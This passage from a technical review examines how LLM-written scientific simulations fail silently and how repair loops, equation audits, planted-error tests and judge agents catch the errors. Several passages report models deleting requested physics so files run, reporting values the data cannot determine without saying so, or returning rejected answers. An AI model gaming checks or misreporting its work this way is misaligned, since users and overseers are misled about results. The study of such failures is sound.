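With ESFlow, 82% of runs succeeded before repair and 85% afterwards, and the three strongest models succeeded in all 84 of their runs after repair. The tools handle units, averaging and weighting, so the model can't get those wrong, but it can still choose the wrong settings. All eight silent failures came from o4-mini, which read "1985–1989" as two separate years in the water-balance task. Repair didn't correct this error because it doesn't cause a crash.

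This approach works only where experts have already built the tools, and ESFlow's 24 tools cover rivers and land surfaces but not the atmosphere or oceans. Zhou and colleagues reply that a small, single-purpose tool is much easier to test than a whole script, and that adding an existing script to the catalogue takes only 10 to 15 lines of description. They also acknowledge that some models will use the existing tools on requests those tools don't suit, and that a change in E3SM's output format could make a validated tool give wrong results without raising an error. For a new kind of analysis, somebody still has to find a test that catches errors even when the script doesn't crash, such as comparing the equations the script solves with the intended ones, which the next section covers.

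### What a round costs

Token cost is the easiest cost to measure, and switching to a better model may reduce it more than improving the repair loop. On Han and colleagues' mathematics questions, a single GPT-4o answer cost $0.018 and was right 69.4% of the time. Resampling until the checker approved an answer cost $0.047 and raised accuracy to 74.0%, while a vote among ten answers cost $0.175 and reached 73.5%. A single unchecked answer from o3-mini cost only $0.007 and was right 87.9% of the time.

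When the check is a large simulation, computing time can cost far more than tokens. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost for 11 simulators of fluids, solids and plasmas. The language model had to choose one setting, such as how fine a grid to use, so that the result was accurate enough without wasting computation. Five models succeeded on 45% to 62% of tasks with one guess, and on 66% to 81% with up to ten trials and feedback after each.

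The language models were compared with a plain scan, which steps through about 20 values in order. The models were allowed half as many trials but typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation. They often erred toward very fine settings, and halving the spacing of a grid can multiply the computation for a run by four or eight, so one needlessly fine trial can use more than several coarse ones. The figures leave out tasks that a model failed, so they understate the computation used per success.

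Cao and colleagues recommend that the model call a scan instead of adjusting the setting by its own judgment. In a further test, letting the model choose where the search starts raised the success rate by 8.6% but doubled the cost, again because the starting values were too cautious. None of the five models is recent (the newest were GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B), so the exact ratios may have changed.

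Repair rounds have to run one after another, so five rounds with a two-hour simulation each take ten hours. Five independent candidates can run in parallel in two hours, but the user then pays for all five simulations even if the first candidate passes.

The time people spend on review is harder to estimate, and none of these studies measured it. Zhou and colleagues argue that a reviewer who must inspect every line of a generated script for silent failures loses most of the time the model saved. If so, the number of wrong answers that reach the reviewer matters more than the number of repair rounds.

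### The cost of a correct answer

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, give a formula for a loop that resamples until enough checkers approve. Their checkers are language models that vote, but the arithmetic also applies to execution checks. If producing a draft costs 1, each of n checkers costs c, and a draft passes with probability A, then

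cost per accepted answer = (1 + nc) / A

One experiment gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem in which the user insists on a wrong answer, and the model answered wrongly 62% of the time. A loop that accepted a draft only when at least four of six checkers approved it needed 2,405 drafts to accept 1,000 answers, and 15.6% of the accepted answers were still wrong. Each accepted answer cost 6.61 times as much as an unchecked draft.

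Checking adds the price of 5.61 drafts to the cost of each answer and lowers the chance of an error by 46.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer outweighs the price of about 12 drafts. An error in a calculation that decides the thickness of a pressure vessel would easily do that much harm, but a wrong answer to a homework question may not.

Watts and Sokol also estimate that more checkers could cut the failure rate to one in a trillion at about 109 times the cost of a draft. They extrapolate from 100 sample responses, and the estimate holds only if the checkers rate some right answer above every wrong one, which a sample that small can't establish. Extra votes help only because the checkers' verdicts vary. A deterministic simulator gives the same verdict every time, so running it six times is no better than running it once.

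Simulator time and human review can be added to the formula. Suppose a draft costs $0.05, the simulation that checks it costs $1, and a person spends $10 worth of time reviewing each answer that passes, catches every wrong one and sends it back to the loop. Let p be the chance that a draft is right, r the false-reject rate, a the false-accept rate, and S the share of accepted answers that are right, from the formula given earlier in the report. Then

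cost per correct accepted answer = (draft + check) / [p(1 − r)] + review / S

The table uses a false-reject rate of 5%.

| | Easy question (p = 0.6, a = 0.2) | Hard question (p = 0.1, a = 0.2) | Hard question, stricter check (p = 0.1, a = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and simulations | $1.84 | $11.05 | $11.05 |
| Human review | $11.40 | $28.95 | $11.89 |
| Total | $13.25 | $40.00 | $22.95 |

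On the hard question, the reviewer receives almost three answers for every correct one under the looser check. The stricter check saves $17 per correct answer, so it would be worth up to $1.62 more per simulation. Doubling token prices would add only about 50 cents.

### When to stop

Another round is worth paying for if

(chance of a new right answer × its value) > (chance of a new accepted wrong answer × its harm) + cost of the round

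The first of these chances falls quickly with more rounds. The table shows Arimbur's counts, summed over seven models on HumanEval, where each model had one attempt and up to four repairs.

| Repair round | Tasks still unsolved | Solved in this round | Rounds paid for per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 (34%) | 2.9 |
| 2 | 151 | 21 (14%) | 7.2 |
| 3 | 130 | 16 (12%) | 8.1 |
| 4 | 114 | 4 (4%) | 28.5 |

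An estimate of what a right answer is worth is a better guide to when to stop than a fixed number of rounds. If wrong programs rarely pass, the loop should stop after the third repair when a solved task is worth ten times the cost of a round, and after the first when it is worth five times that cost. Verma recommends about two retries for any budget, but in that experiment they produced only about half of the total gain.

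Even when repair rounds are free, the chance of a wrong answer can determine whether they are worthwhile. In the Earth-system study, repairing 111 crashed free-code runs produced 6 successes and 39 silent failures. Repair was therefore worthwhile only if a right result was worth more than 6.5 times the harm of a believable wrong one. With ESFlow, repairing 23 crashes produced 6 successes and no silent failures, so repair was worthwhile as long as the computing was affordable. A repair loop that detects only crashes should withhold repaired results until a separate check has tested the numbers.

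The type of error also affects whether to repair a program or start again. In Arimbur's experiment, models eventually fixed about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors on HumanEval, but only 45% of the cases where a program ran and gave the wrong output. So it is reasonable to try repair first after a crash and a fresh attempt first after a wrong result. If a repaired program is almost identical to the previous one, the model is probably anchored to it, and the next attempt should leave the old program out of the prompt.

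If several fresh attempts give the same answer and the check rejects them all, the check is worth examining before generating more drafts. It may be rejecting most correct answers, as Raza and Milic-Frayling's solver check did on law-school questions.

For expensive simulators, the limit should be on total computing time, since a single run on a fine grid can take longer than all the earlier rounds combined. A loop that reaches its limit should also be able to report that it has no accepted answer. Han and colleagues' system instead returned the most common of the rejected answers. That makes sense on a benchmark where a blank answer scores zero, but a user could easily mistake a rejected answer for one that had passed.

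## Audits of simulations that ran without errors

When a language model gives a simulator the wrong problem, the simulator often solves it without any warning. To find out how common these failures are, researchers have checked whether completed simulations matched what the user had asked for.

### What an input file has to specify

Suppose we want to know how a 10 cm bar with insulated sides warms up from 20°C. A heater holds its left end at 100°C, while its right end loses heat to air at 20°C. The input file has to specify six things, and the table shows what happens if a model gets any one wrong.

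| What the file specifies | Correct choice | Wrong choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing equations | Heat flows, and temperatures change over time | No change over time | The final temperatures appear immediately |
| Boundary conditions | The right end loses heat to the air | The right end stays at 20°C | The right end is at 20°C instead of 95°C |
| Initial conditions | The bar starts at 20°C | The bar starts at 100°C | The bar cools slightly instead of warming up |
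| Material values | Conductivity of 3 | Conductivity of 0.3 | The right end settles at 68°C instead of 95°C |
| Time scheme | One-minute steps | One-hour steps | The timing of the warm-up is wrong |
| Mesh (the cells that divide up the bar) | 100 cells | 3 cells | Early temperatures near the heater come out blurred |

The boundary condition is the easiest to work through. Once the temperatures stop changing, as much heat arrives at the right end through the bar as leaves it to the air. If the conductivity is 3 W/m·K and each square metre of the end loses 2 W for every degree above the air temperature, the end's temperature T satisfies

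3 × (100 − T) / 0.1 = 2 × (T − 20)

so T is 95°C. A model may instead fix the right end at 20°C, as one did in a similar problem that Song, Liu and colleagues describe in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026). The simulated temperatures then fall in a straight line from 100°C to 20°C, when they should fall in a straight line from 100°C to 95°C. Both lines are smooth, and both look reasonable for a bar between a heater and cool air. But the wrong one has 2,400 W flowing through each square metre of the bar instead of 150 W, which is 16 times too much.

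### How MooseBench rebuilds the equations

Song and colleagues wrote MooseBench, a set of 220 tasks for MOOSE, an open-source simulator widely used by engineers for problems that combine several kinds of physics. Heat conduction is the subject of 102 tasks. The rest cover flow through porous materials, elastic and permanent deformation, and the evolving boundaries between phases of a material. Each task describes a problem in ordinary technical language, with all the necessary numbers but no MOOSE command names. An expert wrote a correct input file for each.

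A MOOSE file consists of named objects, each of which adds a fixed piece to the mathematical problem. The table lists the main pieces for the bar. In it, ρc is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre by one degree, k is the conductivity and h is the rate of heat loss to the air. The weights come from Song and colleagues' scale.

| In the input file | What it adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | ρc ∂T/∂t, the change over time | 4 |
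| HeatConduction | −∇·(k∇T), the flow of heat | 3 |
| DirichletBC | T = 100 at the left end | 2 |
| ConvectiveHeatFluxBC | Heat loss of h(T − 20) at the right end | 2 |
| Initial condition | T = 20 at the start | 2 |
| Material value | k = 3 | 1 |

The first two objects together give the heat equation, ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = 0. If a model leaves out the first, the equation becomes ∇·(k∇T) = 0, which doesn't involve time.

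An ordinary program can therefore work out which equation a file encodes without running the simulation. It looks up each object in a table and lists the resulting terms, along with the boundary conditions, initial conditions, coefficients and whether the problem changes over time. Then it compares this list with the one from the expert's file, treating objects that do the same thing under different names as equal and ignoring variable names. The table covers 762 of the 766 terms in the experts' files.

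Each item in the expert's list is a checkpoint, and the *Intent Fidelity Score* is

1 − (total weight of failed checkpoints) / (total weight of all checkpoints)

For the bar, the weights add up to 14. A file that fixes the right end at 20°C fails one checkpoint with a weight of 2, so it scores 1 − 2/14 = 0.86. If the question had asked only for the final temperatures, the time term and the initial condition would drop out, the weights would add up to 8, and a file with the same mistake would score 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

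Song and colleagues count a simulation as right if it scores at least 0.85. In this simplified example, the simulation of the bar would pass in one version and fail in the other, although the error at the right end is 75 degrees in both. Among the models' actual outputs, those with mistakes only in the boundary conditions scored 0.74 on average, and those with mistakes only in coefficients or materials scored 0.94. The pass mark therefore tends to catch mistakes in boundary conditions but miss mistakes in coefficients or materials.

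The weights rest on expert judgment. A missing heat source has a weight of only 0.7, lower than that of a wrong value, although in one of the researchers' own examples the omission removed the entire effect that the user wanted to simulate.

### Repair guided by crashes or by equations

Song and colleagues compared two ways of repairing the files that models wrote. In both, a fixed program also filled in mechanical details such as missing parameters. With execution-only repair, the model revised its file using MOOSE's runtime log. With equation-based repair, the model first listed the equations and conditions that the question implied and wrote the file from that list. The system then rebuilt the equations from the file and reported any differences from the list. The model had up to two rounds to correct them, and the system kept a revision only if it raised the score.

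The table shows percentages of all 220 tasks, with the final files scored against the experts' versions.

| Model | Repair | Ran | Ran and right | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution only | 83.2 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4 | 60.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution only | 82.3 | 42.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8 | 56.8 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution only | 74.1 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
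| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7 | 60.0 | 27.7 |

With execution-only repair, 39–40% of the tasks ended in a simulation that ran but was wrong. Equation-based repair reduced this to 28–31%. Of the simulations that ran, about half were wrong with execution-only repair and about a third with equation-based repair.

"Ran" includes any file for which MOOSE started solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds, so some of these simulations may have crashed later.

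Equation-based repair also started with the model listing the equations, so the feedback wasn't the only difference between the methods. In a separate experiment without the program that filled in details, Claude's average score was 0.744 when it wrote files directly, 0.800 when it worked from its own list of equations, and 0.816 after equation feedback, so most of its gain came from listing the equations first. DeepSeek's scores were 0.599, 0.668 and 0.782, so more of its gain came from the feedback.

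Giving DeepSeek excerpts from MOOSE's official documentation hardly helped. With execution-only repair, 38.2% of tasks still ended in a simulation that ran but was wrong.

### What the score leaves out

The Intent Fidelity Score doesn't cover the mesh, the size of the numerical errors or whether the solution converged. It can also miss wrong coefficients if the file defines them through a chain of material settings. To test this, Song and colleagues made 30 pairs of files, with a deliberate error in one file of each pair, and ran both versions in MOOSE. Every simulation converged. Errors in the structure of the equations lowered the score, but some wrong coefficients left it close to 1 even though they changed the results considerably.

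The researchers therefore added a separate comparison of material values. Of 176 files where this was possible, 32 had a high Intent Fidelity Score but poor agreement on the values. When DeepSeek received a list of the mismatches for 22 such files, it corrected nearly all of them.

This gap matters because equation-based repair seems to make coefficients worse. Claude's equation-term score rose from 0.742 with execution-only repair to 0.924 with equation-based repair, while its coefficient score fell from 0.745 to 0.633. The coefficient score also fell for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Some coefficient mismatches may be harmless differences in how a file expresses a value. In one case, the program read a diffusivity as text instead of a number.

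A more basic limitation is that someone with a new problem has no expert file to compare against, so the repair loop uses the model's own list of equations as its reference. If the model interprets "cooled by air at 20°C" as "held at 20°C", the list and the input file will match because they share the error. Having another model write the list helped little. DeepSeek's average score was 0.772 with lists written by GPT-5.4 and 0.765 with its own. But the list is much shorter than the input file, so a person can check it more easily.

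### Audits in other fields

This method needs input files whose parts correspond directly to terms in an equation. OpenFOAM, a popular fluid simulator, doesn't make its equations visible this way, so researchers audit its simulations by comparing the results with those of a reference simulation.

The largest part of *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) is FoamBench, a set of 126 OpenFOAM cases. 110 are variations on 11 tutorials, and experts designed the other 16 to require a new geometry or a different turbulence model. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added 100 harder cases, including rotating pumps and supersonic jets, and scored the original 126 with different requirements. A simulation had to finish, meet numerical standards such as stability, and give acceptable values for the quantities the user wanted.

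*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 169 problems in molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of individual atoms. The agents had to report quantities such as density or stiffness to within 5% of a reference value. They had time for about three attempts at each simulation.

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) studied CMBAgent, a system for astrophysics research. CMBAgent attempted each of 14 calculations ten times using CAMB, a program that models the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A run counted as complete if it produced a data file of the right shape. Each run's score, from 0 to 1, was the accuracy of its input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of its output.

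The table gives the results for the best system in each study, or a range where two systems did about equally well.

| Study | Tasks | Ran | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somasekharan and colleagues | 110 tutorial variations | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Somasekharan and colleagues | 16 expert-designed cases | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | The same 126 cases | 97.6% | 41.3% |
| Yin and colleagues | 100 harder cases | 72.0% | 6.0% |
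| Kumar and colleagues | Easy molecular problems | 84–98% | 21% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Hard molecular problems | 60–68% | 4% |
| Rawat and Flek | 14 calculations, with documentation | 96% | Score of 0.85 |
| Rawat and Flek | 14 calculations, no documentation | 62% | Score of 0.15 |

In every field, some simulations run but give wrong answers, though the share depends heavily on how "ran" and "right" are defined. The molecular study counts simulations that crashed as having run. Its agents answered only 33–37% of the easy problems and 24–25% of the hard ones, so most of their failures were easy to notice. When they did answer, they were right about 60% of the time on easy problems and 16% on hard ones.

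The standards for a right answer differ just as much. Somasekharan and colleagues accepted a normalized squared error of up to 10%. Because the errors are squared, a flow that was 30% too fast everywhere would have passed, with an error of 9%. Yin and colleagues failed a simulation if it lacked evidence that it met a requirement. On their harder cases, 62% of simulations met the numerical standards, but only 7% had acceptable values for the requested quantities. Some of the rest may have been right but not recorded the necessary data.

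A mismatch with the reference doesn't always mean the model made an error. Five human experts worked on 50 of the molecular problems, and 8 of their 95 values fell outside the 5% tolerance. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) describes FlamePilot, an agent that solved 7 of the 16 expert-designed fluid cases, up from the previous best of 4. In some cases, the researchers judged its mesh better than the reference mesh.

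Ranking systems by completed runs can place a less accurate one above a more accurate one. On the 126 fluid cases, Yin and colleagues found that one agent, Foam-Agent, completed 59.5% and got 4.0% right, while another, ChatCFD, completed 34.9% and got 16.7% right. The 315-case benchmark that accompanies ChatCFD would not show this difference because, according to *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), it counts a simulation as successful if it runs.

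Somasekharan and colleagues also tested Foam-Agent with and without a reviewer, a component that uses error messages to revise the files. On the tutorial variations, the reviewer raised the share of simulations that ran from 37.3% to 83.6% and the share that met the accuracy standard from 20.0% to 33.6%. The share that ran but missed the standard therefore rose from 17.3% to 50.0%, the same pattern as in the Earth-system study. About 18 of those 50 percentage points were near misses, with errors of 10–30%.

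Documentation made far more difference in astrophysics than with MOOSE. Without it, about 47% of CMBAgent's runs used mostly correct parameters but produced an inaccurate curve, typically because of a plausible but wrong command. These runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that probably knew little about CAMB. The MOOSE errors more often came from choosing the wrong equations or boundary conditions, which documentation of individual commands does less to prevent.

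None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current error rates may be lower. The best fluid-simulation results in the table come from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the molecular study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

Not every departure from the instructions matters. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, classify errors by whether they affect the result and whether the user would notice. They give the example of a molecular simulation that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second):

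- With steps of 1 femtosecond, the simulation takes longer but the result is still valid. This is a *benign* error.
- With steps of 3 femtoseconds, the simulation finishes but gives distorted results. This is a *silent* error.
- With steps of 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes. This is a *loud* error.

The moderate mistake is the most dangerous here because the smaller one does no harm and the larger one is obvious. A mistake's category can also depend on what the user wants to know. In the bar example, starting at the wrong temperature is benign if the user wants only the final temperatures, but silent if the user wants to know how long the bar takes to warm up.

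Park and colleagues used these categories to test Paimon, a system in which several agents share the work of a simulation and others review it. The task was to calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. Of 30 complete runs, 22 had no errors, 4 had benign errors and 4 had silent errors. When a single agent did all the work, 17 runs passed, 1 had a loud error and 12 had silent errors. The researchers caution that the single agent wasn't the best possible version, so the comparison doesn't show that teams of agents are generally more reliable.

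Four of Paimon's runs ended with a result that hadn't converged. In three, the user received a warning and a recommendation to run a longer simulation, so the researchers classified the error as benign. In the fourth, the user received no warning, so the error was silent.

### Where the missed errors enter

These audits found mistakes at every stage of the work. The table's last column shows whether comparing equations, as Song and colleagues do, would reveal each kind of mistake.

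| Where the error enters | Example | Would comparing equations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | It asks for a value that the data cannot determine | No |
| Equations and conditions | Two substances should react, but the file leaves out the link between them | Yes, if the reference is right |
| Values and settings | One missing CAMB setting changes the output about 100,000-fold | Sometimes |
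| Geometry and mesh | Two obstacles in a fluid have the wrong shape or position | No |
| Repair | The model deletes the part that caused a crash | Yes, if the comparison comes after the repair |
| Measurement | The simulation is right, but the analysis uses the wrong option | No |

The error in the question comes from one of four longer research tasks that Rawat and Flek gave CMBAgent. They supplied data on exploding stars and asked for two numbers, including the present expansion rate of the universe, which these data can't determine without a separate measurement of distance. CMBAgent reported a rate in all four completed runs, but the value reflected only the range it had been allowed to search. Rawat and Flek describe the rate as an unauthorised addition, although they requested it in the prompt printed in their appendix. The real failure was that CMBAgent didn't report that the data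 couldn't answer the question. A second simulation with the same data and range would have agreed with the first.

Repair can cause extreme errors. In one MooseBench task about elastic deformation, the model's file referred to a material property it hadn't defined. Execution-only repair removed the stress terms along with the faulty reference, leaving a file that MOOSE could read but that contained no physics. Its score fell from 0.61 to 0. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists the removal of requested features among the recurring failures of models that write simulation inputs.

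Pressure to produce something that runs has a similar effect. When Song and colleagues told DeepSeek to write a minimal version that would run if it found the full problem too difficult, the number of files that MOOSE accepted rose from 4 to 16 out of 20. But one of the accepted files was supposed to model a two-dimensional steel part that absorbs carbon while it cools. It instead modeled a one-dimensional line that had a temperature but no carbon.

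Measurement errors are hard to find because the simulation itself may be correct. To measure how far lithium ions travel, Park and colleagues' agent had to subtract any drift of the whole electrolyte. Without help reading the documentation, in 99 of 100 scripts it used an option that subtracts the average movement of the lithium ions instead. Resampling would almost never have produced a correct script, and a majority vote would have chosen an incorrect one.

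Checking that the result has a sensible size would also have missed some measurement errors. In tests of the full procedure before the researchers added reviewing agents, 17.8% of the runs that reached the final stage failed but still gave a value within a factor of two of the published one. Reviewing agents reduced that share to 7.5%.

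## Tests with planted errors and known answers

An audit can count only the errors that the auditors find. When researchers plant the errors themselves, they know which programs are faulty, so they can measure how many faults a check misses and how often it flags a correct program. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, suggests using this method to grade tests written by AI agents.

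### Whether models notice a broken solver

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 32 short Python programs that solve textbook equations for heat, waves and fluids. They then broke a copy of each program with a small change, such as flipping a sign, adding a term or disabling a step. The broken programs still run, but their results may oscillate or grow without limit.

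In one experiment, researchers showed eight open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) four accounts of the same system: code, equations, a description in words and a table of numbers from a run. Either all four matched or the researchers had altered exactly one. Each model had to decide whether the accounts matched and, if not, which one was wrong.

The models reported a mismatch in 47% of cases where there was none and in 63% of cases where the code was broken. A verdict that everything matches is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound. By the formula given earlier, it multiplies the odds by only 0.53/0.37, or about 1.4. Newer models in the Qwen family were better at finding the altered account, but they raised about as many false alarms as older ones.

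In 21% of the cases with broken code, the models wrongly identified the table of numbers as the source of the error. A loop that acted on this judgment would discard correct data and keep the faulty program. The models also relied on the names in the code. When the researchers replaced meaningful names with ones like "foobar1", the models became 6.4 points worse at identifying a wrong equation, even though the equation had not changed.

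Another experiment measured how much running the code improves accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether a program was physically valid, first by reading it and then with up to six chances to modify and run it or analyse its output. Execution raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy by 9.3 points when extended reasoning was off. Gemini 3.7 with extended reasoning was already right 93% of the time from reading alone, and gained only 1.9 points. The original programs average 58 lines, so reading may work much less well on a full-sized simulator.

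Running code didn't always correct a mistaken initial judgment. When the comments in the code came from a different type of solver, Gemini 2.5 without extended reasoning accepted only 25% of the correct programs, even after it could run them.

### A right verdict for the wrong reason

In one test, Gemini 2.5 correctly rejected a broken program for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, but misidentified the error. The program's output had turned into invalid numbers after a few steps, and Gemini attributed this to the formula for the speed of a shock wave, which was correct. The actual error was a reversed subtraction, which made fluid flowing into a cell lower the cell's value instead of raising it.

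An accuracy score counts this as a success, but a repair based on the diagnosis would rewrite a correct formula and leave the reversed subtraction in place. The program would probably fail again, wasting a round. Worse, the model might hide the symptom, for example by capping the values, which would leave the error in place but make it harder to notice.

To see how often this happens, Berman and colleagues had a stronger model compare the explanations for correct rejections with the actual faults. For Gemini 2.5 with extended reasoning, 21% of explanations made a false claim about the code and 31% missed every real fault. Gemini 3.7 always identified at least one real fault and made false claims in only 3–5% of cases. A human expert who reviewed 20 explanations disagreed with the stronger model about two claims it had marked false, both by Gemini 2.5, so the 21% may be slightly too high.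 With a weaker model, it seems safer for a repair loop to pass on the observed symptom than the model's explanation of the cause.

Even Gemini 3.7 with extended reasoning sometimes approved a broken program. One solver for the wave equation wrongly included an extra force. The model ran a numerical test, found that the results matched the expected values within a tolerance, and approved the program. The test didn't measure anything that the extra force would have changed. Checking whether the total energy stayed constant might have exposed the error.

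### Checks that need no reference answer

Numerical analysts have long used tests like the energy check, which look for properties that any correct solution must have. In the previous section's example, a heater holds the left end of a bar at 100°C, and the right end loses heat to air at 20°C and should settle at 95°C. Suppose a model's input file wrongly holds the right end at 20°C.

| Check | What should happen | Result for the faulty file |
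|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Once temperatures settle, as much heat leaves the bar as enters it | Passes, with 2,400 W per square metre going in and out |
| Limiting case | With no heat loss to the air, the whole bar reaches 100°C | Fails, because the right end stays at 20°C |
| Grid refinement | As the cells get smaller, the temperatures approach fixed values | Passes, but approaches the wrong values |
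| Well-posedness | There is exactly one solution, and small changes in the data change it only slightly | Passes |

Only the limiting case reveals the mistake, because it changes the condition that is wrong in the file. A solver that loses heat between cells would instead fail the conservation check. If both ends of the bar were insulated and the question gave no starting temperature, any uniform temperature would satisfy the equations for the final state. The problem would fail the well-posedness check, though a solver might still return a number.

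Grid refinement means running the simulation again with smaller cells and comparing the results. For many standard methods, halving the cell size should cut the error to about a quarter, so a different rate can indicate a bug. The time step should be refined and checked in the same way. *Reliability by Architecture* includes a test on a column of wet, porous material under a load, a problem with an exact solution. The table gives the largest errors at four sampled times.

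| Cells | Longest time step | Error in pressure | Error in displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 s | 1.05% | 3.32% |
| 80 | 0.25 s | 0.99% | 3.09% |
| 80 | 0.0625 s | 0.33% | 1.07% |

Doubling the number of cells barely reduced the error, while cutting the time step to a quarter removed about two thirds of it. Someone who refined only the grid and didn't have the exact solution would probably see two very similar results and might conclude that they were accurate.

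### Comparing with a known result

Sometimes the known answer is a trusted published result. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) had a team of AI agents repeat a published analysis of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole that orbits a star. All 14 values agreed with the published ones to within three standard errors, but the 10 that describe how strongly the X-rays are polarised were all below the published ones, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors.

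The 10 values come from overlapping data, so they would tend to err in the same direction, but the pattern still suggested a systematic cause. A check that applied a tolerance to each value separately would have passed them all. The agents reported the offset but didn't find its cause. A related project traced it to how the analysis weighted the detected X-rays.

An independent solver can also serve as the comparison. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) had agents build three models of a chemical reactor from one detailed specification. For the main electric current, the three models typically differed from each other by about 0.04% of the peak value, and from a model in COMSOL, a commercial simulator, by 0.7%. This is good evidence that the agents implemented the equations correctly.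 But the COMSOL model used the same equations and parameters, so the comparison couldn't reveal a mistake in the specification.

### The Judge Agent

Many users of language models lack the expertise to apply the classical checks. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes a system that automates these checks. A language model first turns the request into a specification that lists the equations, the boundary and initial conditions, the desired output and the tolerance.

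Before the simulation runs, the Judge Agent checks that the units are consistent, the conditions are complete, the problem is well-posed, the numerical method is stable and the simulation doesn't need too much computing power. If a check fails, the language model can redesign the simulation up to three times. After the run, the Judge Agent looks for violations of conservation laws, broken symmetries and impossible values such as negative concentrations.

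Yang tested the system on 134 cases: 12 problems used to develop it, 72 tasks from outside scientists and 50 problems designed to make it fail.

| Checks used | Silent failures in 134 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 56 (42%) |
| Before the run only | 8 (6%) |
| Before and after the run | 2 (1.5%) |

On the 72 outside tasks, the success rate rose from 53% to 89%. The remaining eight tasks make up 11%, far more than the 1.5% of silent failures, because most of them didn't produce a wrong answer. The Judge Agent rejected three because they had no well-defined solution and two because their wording was ambiguous. Another two ran out of memory. The last one gave a wrong answer, but it also failed the final checks.

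The benefit was greatest on difficult problems. Successes rose from 7 to 19 out of 24 on research-level tasks and from 14 to 18 out of 18 on textbook tasks. The check for well-posedness and stability contributed the most. Without it, successes on the outside tasks fell from 64 to 50.

Both remaining silent failures involved systems that can behave in more than one way. A thin ruler pressed at both ends, for example, will bow to one side, but staying straight also satisfies the equations. A solver can therefore return the straight solution and pass every check, including the one for symmetry. Yang proposes repeating such simulations with slightly different inputs to see whether the result changes sharply, but has not tested this.

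A larger gap is that the Judge Agent mainly tests whether the simulation properly solves its specification, which a language model writes. Given 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, the model wrote wrong equations for four. The checks caught some of these errors because the units or parameters made no sense. A specification with sensible units could still pass if it describes a different problem from the one requested, the kind of error the Intent Fidelity Score measures.

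The figures also need independent confirmation. Yang is the paper's only author and founded the company that develops the system. As a safeguard, an independent coordinator collected the 72 outside tasks, and the scientists who submitted them evaluated the results. But the three outside researchers who repeated the work ran only the 12 development problems. The paper also contradicts itself. The main text and the supplement name different language models, and the main text reports two errors that the final checks missed, while the supplement lists three. A large reduction in silent failures is plausible, but the 1.5% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

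### Moving the work into fixed code

*Reliability by Architecture* describes a workflow for simulating the underground storage of carbon dioxide with GEOS, an open-source simulator. Ordinary code prepares parts of the simulation as well as checking it. A language model interprets the request and writes the parts of the input file that the code doesn't cover. The table shows the results of 20 attempts with each version as the researchers added components.

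| Version of the workflow | Files in a valid format | Simulations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 | 0 |
| With documentation and examples added | 20 | 0 |
| With code that corrects the file's structure added | 20 | 0 |
| With code that calculates starting conditions and well settings added | 20 | 20 |

The model learned the format from the documentation, but not how to set up the physics. For example, before the last step, none of its 10 attempts at one problem had the requested initial pressure and temperature. But the researchers had used the same two problems to develop the code, so the score of 20 out of 20 doesn't estimate performance on new problems.

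During development, a conservation check passed simulations of the wrong problem, as it does for the faulty bar. The simulations were supposed to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then stop. In the model's files, the rate was 5 or 10 kg per second and injection didn't stop. The mass-balance check still passed because the amount stored matched the amount injected. The researchers then added code that compares the injection rate and stopping time with the request.

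The researchers also planted seven defects in a valid file and ran it without the checks that normally come first. Four of the defects stopped the simulator and one failed the physics checks, but two passed. One gave the rock a negative density, which the physics checks missed because they look only at the fluid's density. The other gave the layer that should seal in the gas the same permeability as the storage layer. When they fed 15 violations directly to the checking functions, all in quantities the functions do examine, the functions caught every one and raised no false alarms on valid data.

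A language model can look for errors that no fixed rule covers. The researchers tested one as a critic on 12 valid files and 12 that each contradicted the request in a way the existing checks would miss. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the valid files and sent the other 11 to a person for review. The researchers therefore left it out of their main workflow.

Zhou found a similar trade-off in the astrophysics system, where agents write new analysis tools. Of 65 planted defects, 47 passed the automatic checks, which mostly test mechanical properties such as whether repeated runs give the same outcome. A second language model then reviewed the code and rejected 46 of those 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes.

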